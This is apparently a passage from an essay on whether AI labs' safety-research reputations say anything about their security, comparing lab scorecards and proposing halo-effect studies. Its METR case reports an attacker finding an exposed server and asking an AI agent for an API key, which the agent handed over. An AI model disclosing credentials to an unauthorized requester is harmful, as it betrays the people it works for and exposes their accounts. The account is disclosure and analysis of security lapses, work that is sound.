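AI Lab Watch was an unfunded one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who stopped maintaining it in September 2025. It used public information to score what labs were doing for safety as percentages. One category covered whether companies were preparing to protect their model weights and code from "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". That level of protection is close to RAND's SL5, which no lab claims to have reached.

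In the last version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 5% for security, Anthropic 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0%. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, according to Stelling and colleagues, so it received credit for other safety work even though its security score was low.

The scores are less useful for choosing between labs. The bar was so high that a lab that could stop a criminal gang and one that couldn't might both have received zero. In the discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader suggested that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but found it hard to capture in objective criteria based on public information. The reader could offer only basic examples, such as Google's use of physical security keys, and wasn't sure what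 a good checklist would include.

Stein-Perlman also expressed doubts about the percentages. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the redesigned site, presents the site mostly as a collection of information and adds, "I don't feel great about the numbers". When asked why the site displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing.

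| | AI Safety Index (2026) | SaferAI (2025) | AI Lab Watch (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents, news, a company survey | Published safety policies only | Public information |
| Who scored | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | One person |
| How it covers weight security | Policy promises, within one of 37 indicators | Measures described in the policy | Preparation against the most capable states |
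| Best security score | No separate score | Amazon, 74% | Google DeepMind, 5% |

The three rankings are not independent. The institute based its safety-framework indicators on SaferAI's and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Anthropic's lead in both the index and SaferAI's ratings is therefore weaker evidence, even about safety, than it would be if the two were separate investigations.

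### Whether raters or readers confuse the two

None of the raters could see how the labs protect their weights, which is a bigger problem than any confusion between safety research and security. There is little sign of such confusion. The institute says it can't assess the protection of weights, SaferAI gives its best containment score to a company in the middle of its table, and AI Lab Watch scored almost every company near zero.

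The institute's panel is the hardest to judge. An expert who respected Anthropic's research could have read its security promises more generously than the same words from xAI. Researchers could test for this by checking whether each expert's grades for a company were suspiciously alike, as Thorndike did with the officers. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so only it can run this check. It could let others do so by publishing the grades without the experts' names.

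Readers can more easily misread the index because they see a letter grade before the page of limitations. According to the index's website, experts rate companies on "key safety and security domains", but none of the six domains is about a company's own security. A reader who sees only the scorecard could reasonably think that Anthropic's C+ covers its defences against theft.

Nobody appears to have measured how many readers make this mistake. Some do distinguish safety from security. For example, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls operational safeguards "a separate concern". The institute could help by removing "security" from its tagline, or by adding a line for model-weight security to the scorecard and marking it "not assessed" for every company.

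### Why safety and security might go together

Good safety research could still be a sign of good security. A lab that takes catastrophic risk seriously has a strong reason to worry about theft. It can also learn from good safety testing when it needs better defences, as Anthropic did before it turned on its ASL-3 protections.

Some people who rate labs also treat security as part of a lab's safety argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 essay by Stein-Perlman, points out that four leading labs now rely on their classifiers and security to keep extremists from getting help with biological weapons. A lab that puts this argument in writing has at least committed itself to maintaining both.

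Money could also produce a correlation between safety rankings and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the index, and all three can afford large research teams and large security teams. But if money explains the whole correlation, a lab's research is no further evidence about its security for a reader who already knows the lab is rich. The research would help the reader distinguish Anthropic's security from a small start-up's, but not from Google's.

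Candour is a third possible link. A lab that publishes unflattering results about its models may be equally frank about its security, and outsiders can then press it to fix the problems it admits. Anthropic's reports contain many such admissions. But candour has more to do with what outsiders know about a lab's security than with how good that security is.

### Why they might come apart

Safety researchers and security engineers do different jobs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI turned to METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour, and to the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done inside its own and Hugging Face's networks.

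Labs are also rewarded differently for safety research and security work. A striking paper on deceptive models brings a lab attention and helps it recruit researchers, but successful patching gives it nothing to announce. Researchers also want to try new tools quickly and share results with colleagues, while security staff want to limit who can run what. A lab with many excellent researchers may therefore have more people asking for exceptions to its security rules and more managers inclined to grant them.

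Google's security may be better than its safety scores suggest. It ranked behind Anthropic and OpenAI in both the index and SaferAI's ratings, but Stein-Perlman and at least one reader thought its security was better than theirs. That is only an impression, and Google's failure to stop Linwei Ding from copying its files is evidence against it. Still, their view shows that people who follow labs closely don't always assume the leader in safety also leads in security.

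### METR's stolen key

METR is the clearest example that skill at safety work doesn't guarantee skill at security. It is one of the most respected evaluators of AI models, and labs rely on it to find weaknesses in their monitoring. In March 2026, someone stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before METR stopped it.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, which held a key to METR's account for public models (METR, 2026). The researcher had put the server online behind a Google login, but had built the app largely by instructing an AI, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could reach the server.

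METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the server, the attacker asked an agent for the key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also installed a separate credential on the server so they could return.

The theft was harder to notice because METR's staff often run huge evaluations and were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. The dashboard did not show all users when the account was hitting its limits. The model developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

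In May, attackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally put a database tool online with a bug that could have exposed unpublished results. Staff had also put some sensitive data about AI models in that database by mistake. An independent researcher found the bug and received a bounty. The attackers had probed the tool too, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

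METR had only a Type I SOC 2 report. A Type II report might not have helped much either, because the stolen key was on a researcher's own server, which an auditor of METR's systems would have had little reason to check.

The case shows that an organisation can be excellent at evaluating AI and still make basic security mistakes. It doesn't show that skill at evaluation and good security are unrelated in general. METR is a small non-profit, and a large lab would be more likely to have staff whose only job is to watch for unusual spending. METR had also taken the most important precaution: the researcher whose server was hacked had no access to confidential models or labs' secrets, and METR believes the attackers reached neither.

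METR deserves praise for publishing the episode. The attackers took donated credits for public models, so METR could probably have kept the theft secret. Instead, it explained why its staff had missed the theft, which is more useful to other organisations than the fact that it happened. However, it waited until the end of August to publish, and it changed some minor wording after showing the post to AI companies it works with. Since March it has hired a security lead, added spending alerts where possible and set up a review for any app that a researcher wants to put online.

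### When a leak counts against safety research

Readers can also make the halo mistake in reverse, by concluding from a security failure that a lab's safety work must be poor. Press coverage of Anthropic's leaks could sometimes lead readers to that conclusion. Axios, for example, contrasted the source-code leak with the company's safety-first image.

The contrast is partly fair, because some of Anthropic's safety claims depend on its security. But a packaging mistake has no bearing on whether Anthropic's researchers have found a good way to detect deception in a model. Other researchers can test that method themselves.

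Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* harshly criticizes the contractors' access to Mythos but stays closer to the evidence. It traces the failure through a chain of suppliers and concludes that neither Mercor nor Anthropic could protect valuable data about models. This judgement about security would apply equally to a lab that had never published a safety paper.

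### How to test for a halo

A researcher could adapt Nisbett and Wilson's experiment to AI labs. Security specialists would rate the security of invented labs after reading a file on each, containing its bug bounty's scope, the exceptions in its SOC 2 report, penetration test results and a timeline of one incident. Half the specialists would also read that a lab's safety research is widely admired, and the other half would read that it is thin. Both groups would see the same security information, so any difference in their average ratings would come from the lab's reputation.

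The labs would have to be invented because specialists would recognise the real ones. For example, an incident involving contractors and a model with its biological filters off could only be Anthropic's. The security evidence should also be detailed enough that the specialists have little reason to treat a lab's research as a clue. If the evidence were vague, they might sensibly raise their rating somewhat because of the research.

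If each specialist rated one lab, the study would need about 64 specialists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation in ratings). Fewer would be enough if each specialist rated several labs. The researcher could repeat the study with journalists, investors and policymakers, who are more likely to use rankings than to read audit reports. A further version could test whether AI researchers make the reverse mistake of judging safety research by a lab's security. It would keep the safety research identical, add a report of a leak to half the files, and ask the AI researchers to rate the research.

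Finding out whether safety and security go together would require confidential access to real labs. Security specialists would try to reach each lab's model weights, or read the results of earlier attempts, and score its defences against a fixed list of attackers. They would work from reports with names and research removed, although some would probably still guess which lab was which. The researcher would then compare the specialists' scores with the index's grades.

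Even that comparison would be weak with only nine companies. The correlation would have to be at least 0.67 to pass the usual test for statistical significance, so the study could easily miss a real but moderate link. Including suppliers and smaller AI companies would help, but they may differ from frontier labs in ways that matter. The specialists' scores would still be valuable on their own, because outsiders could use them to judge the labs' security directly instead of inferring it from their reputation for safety.
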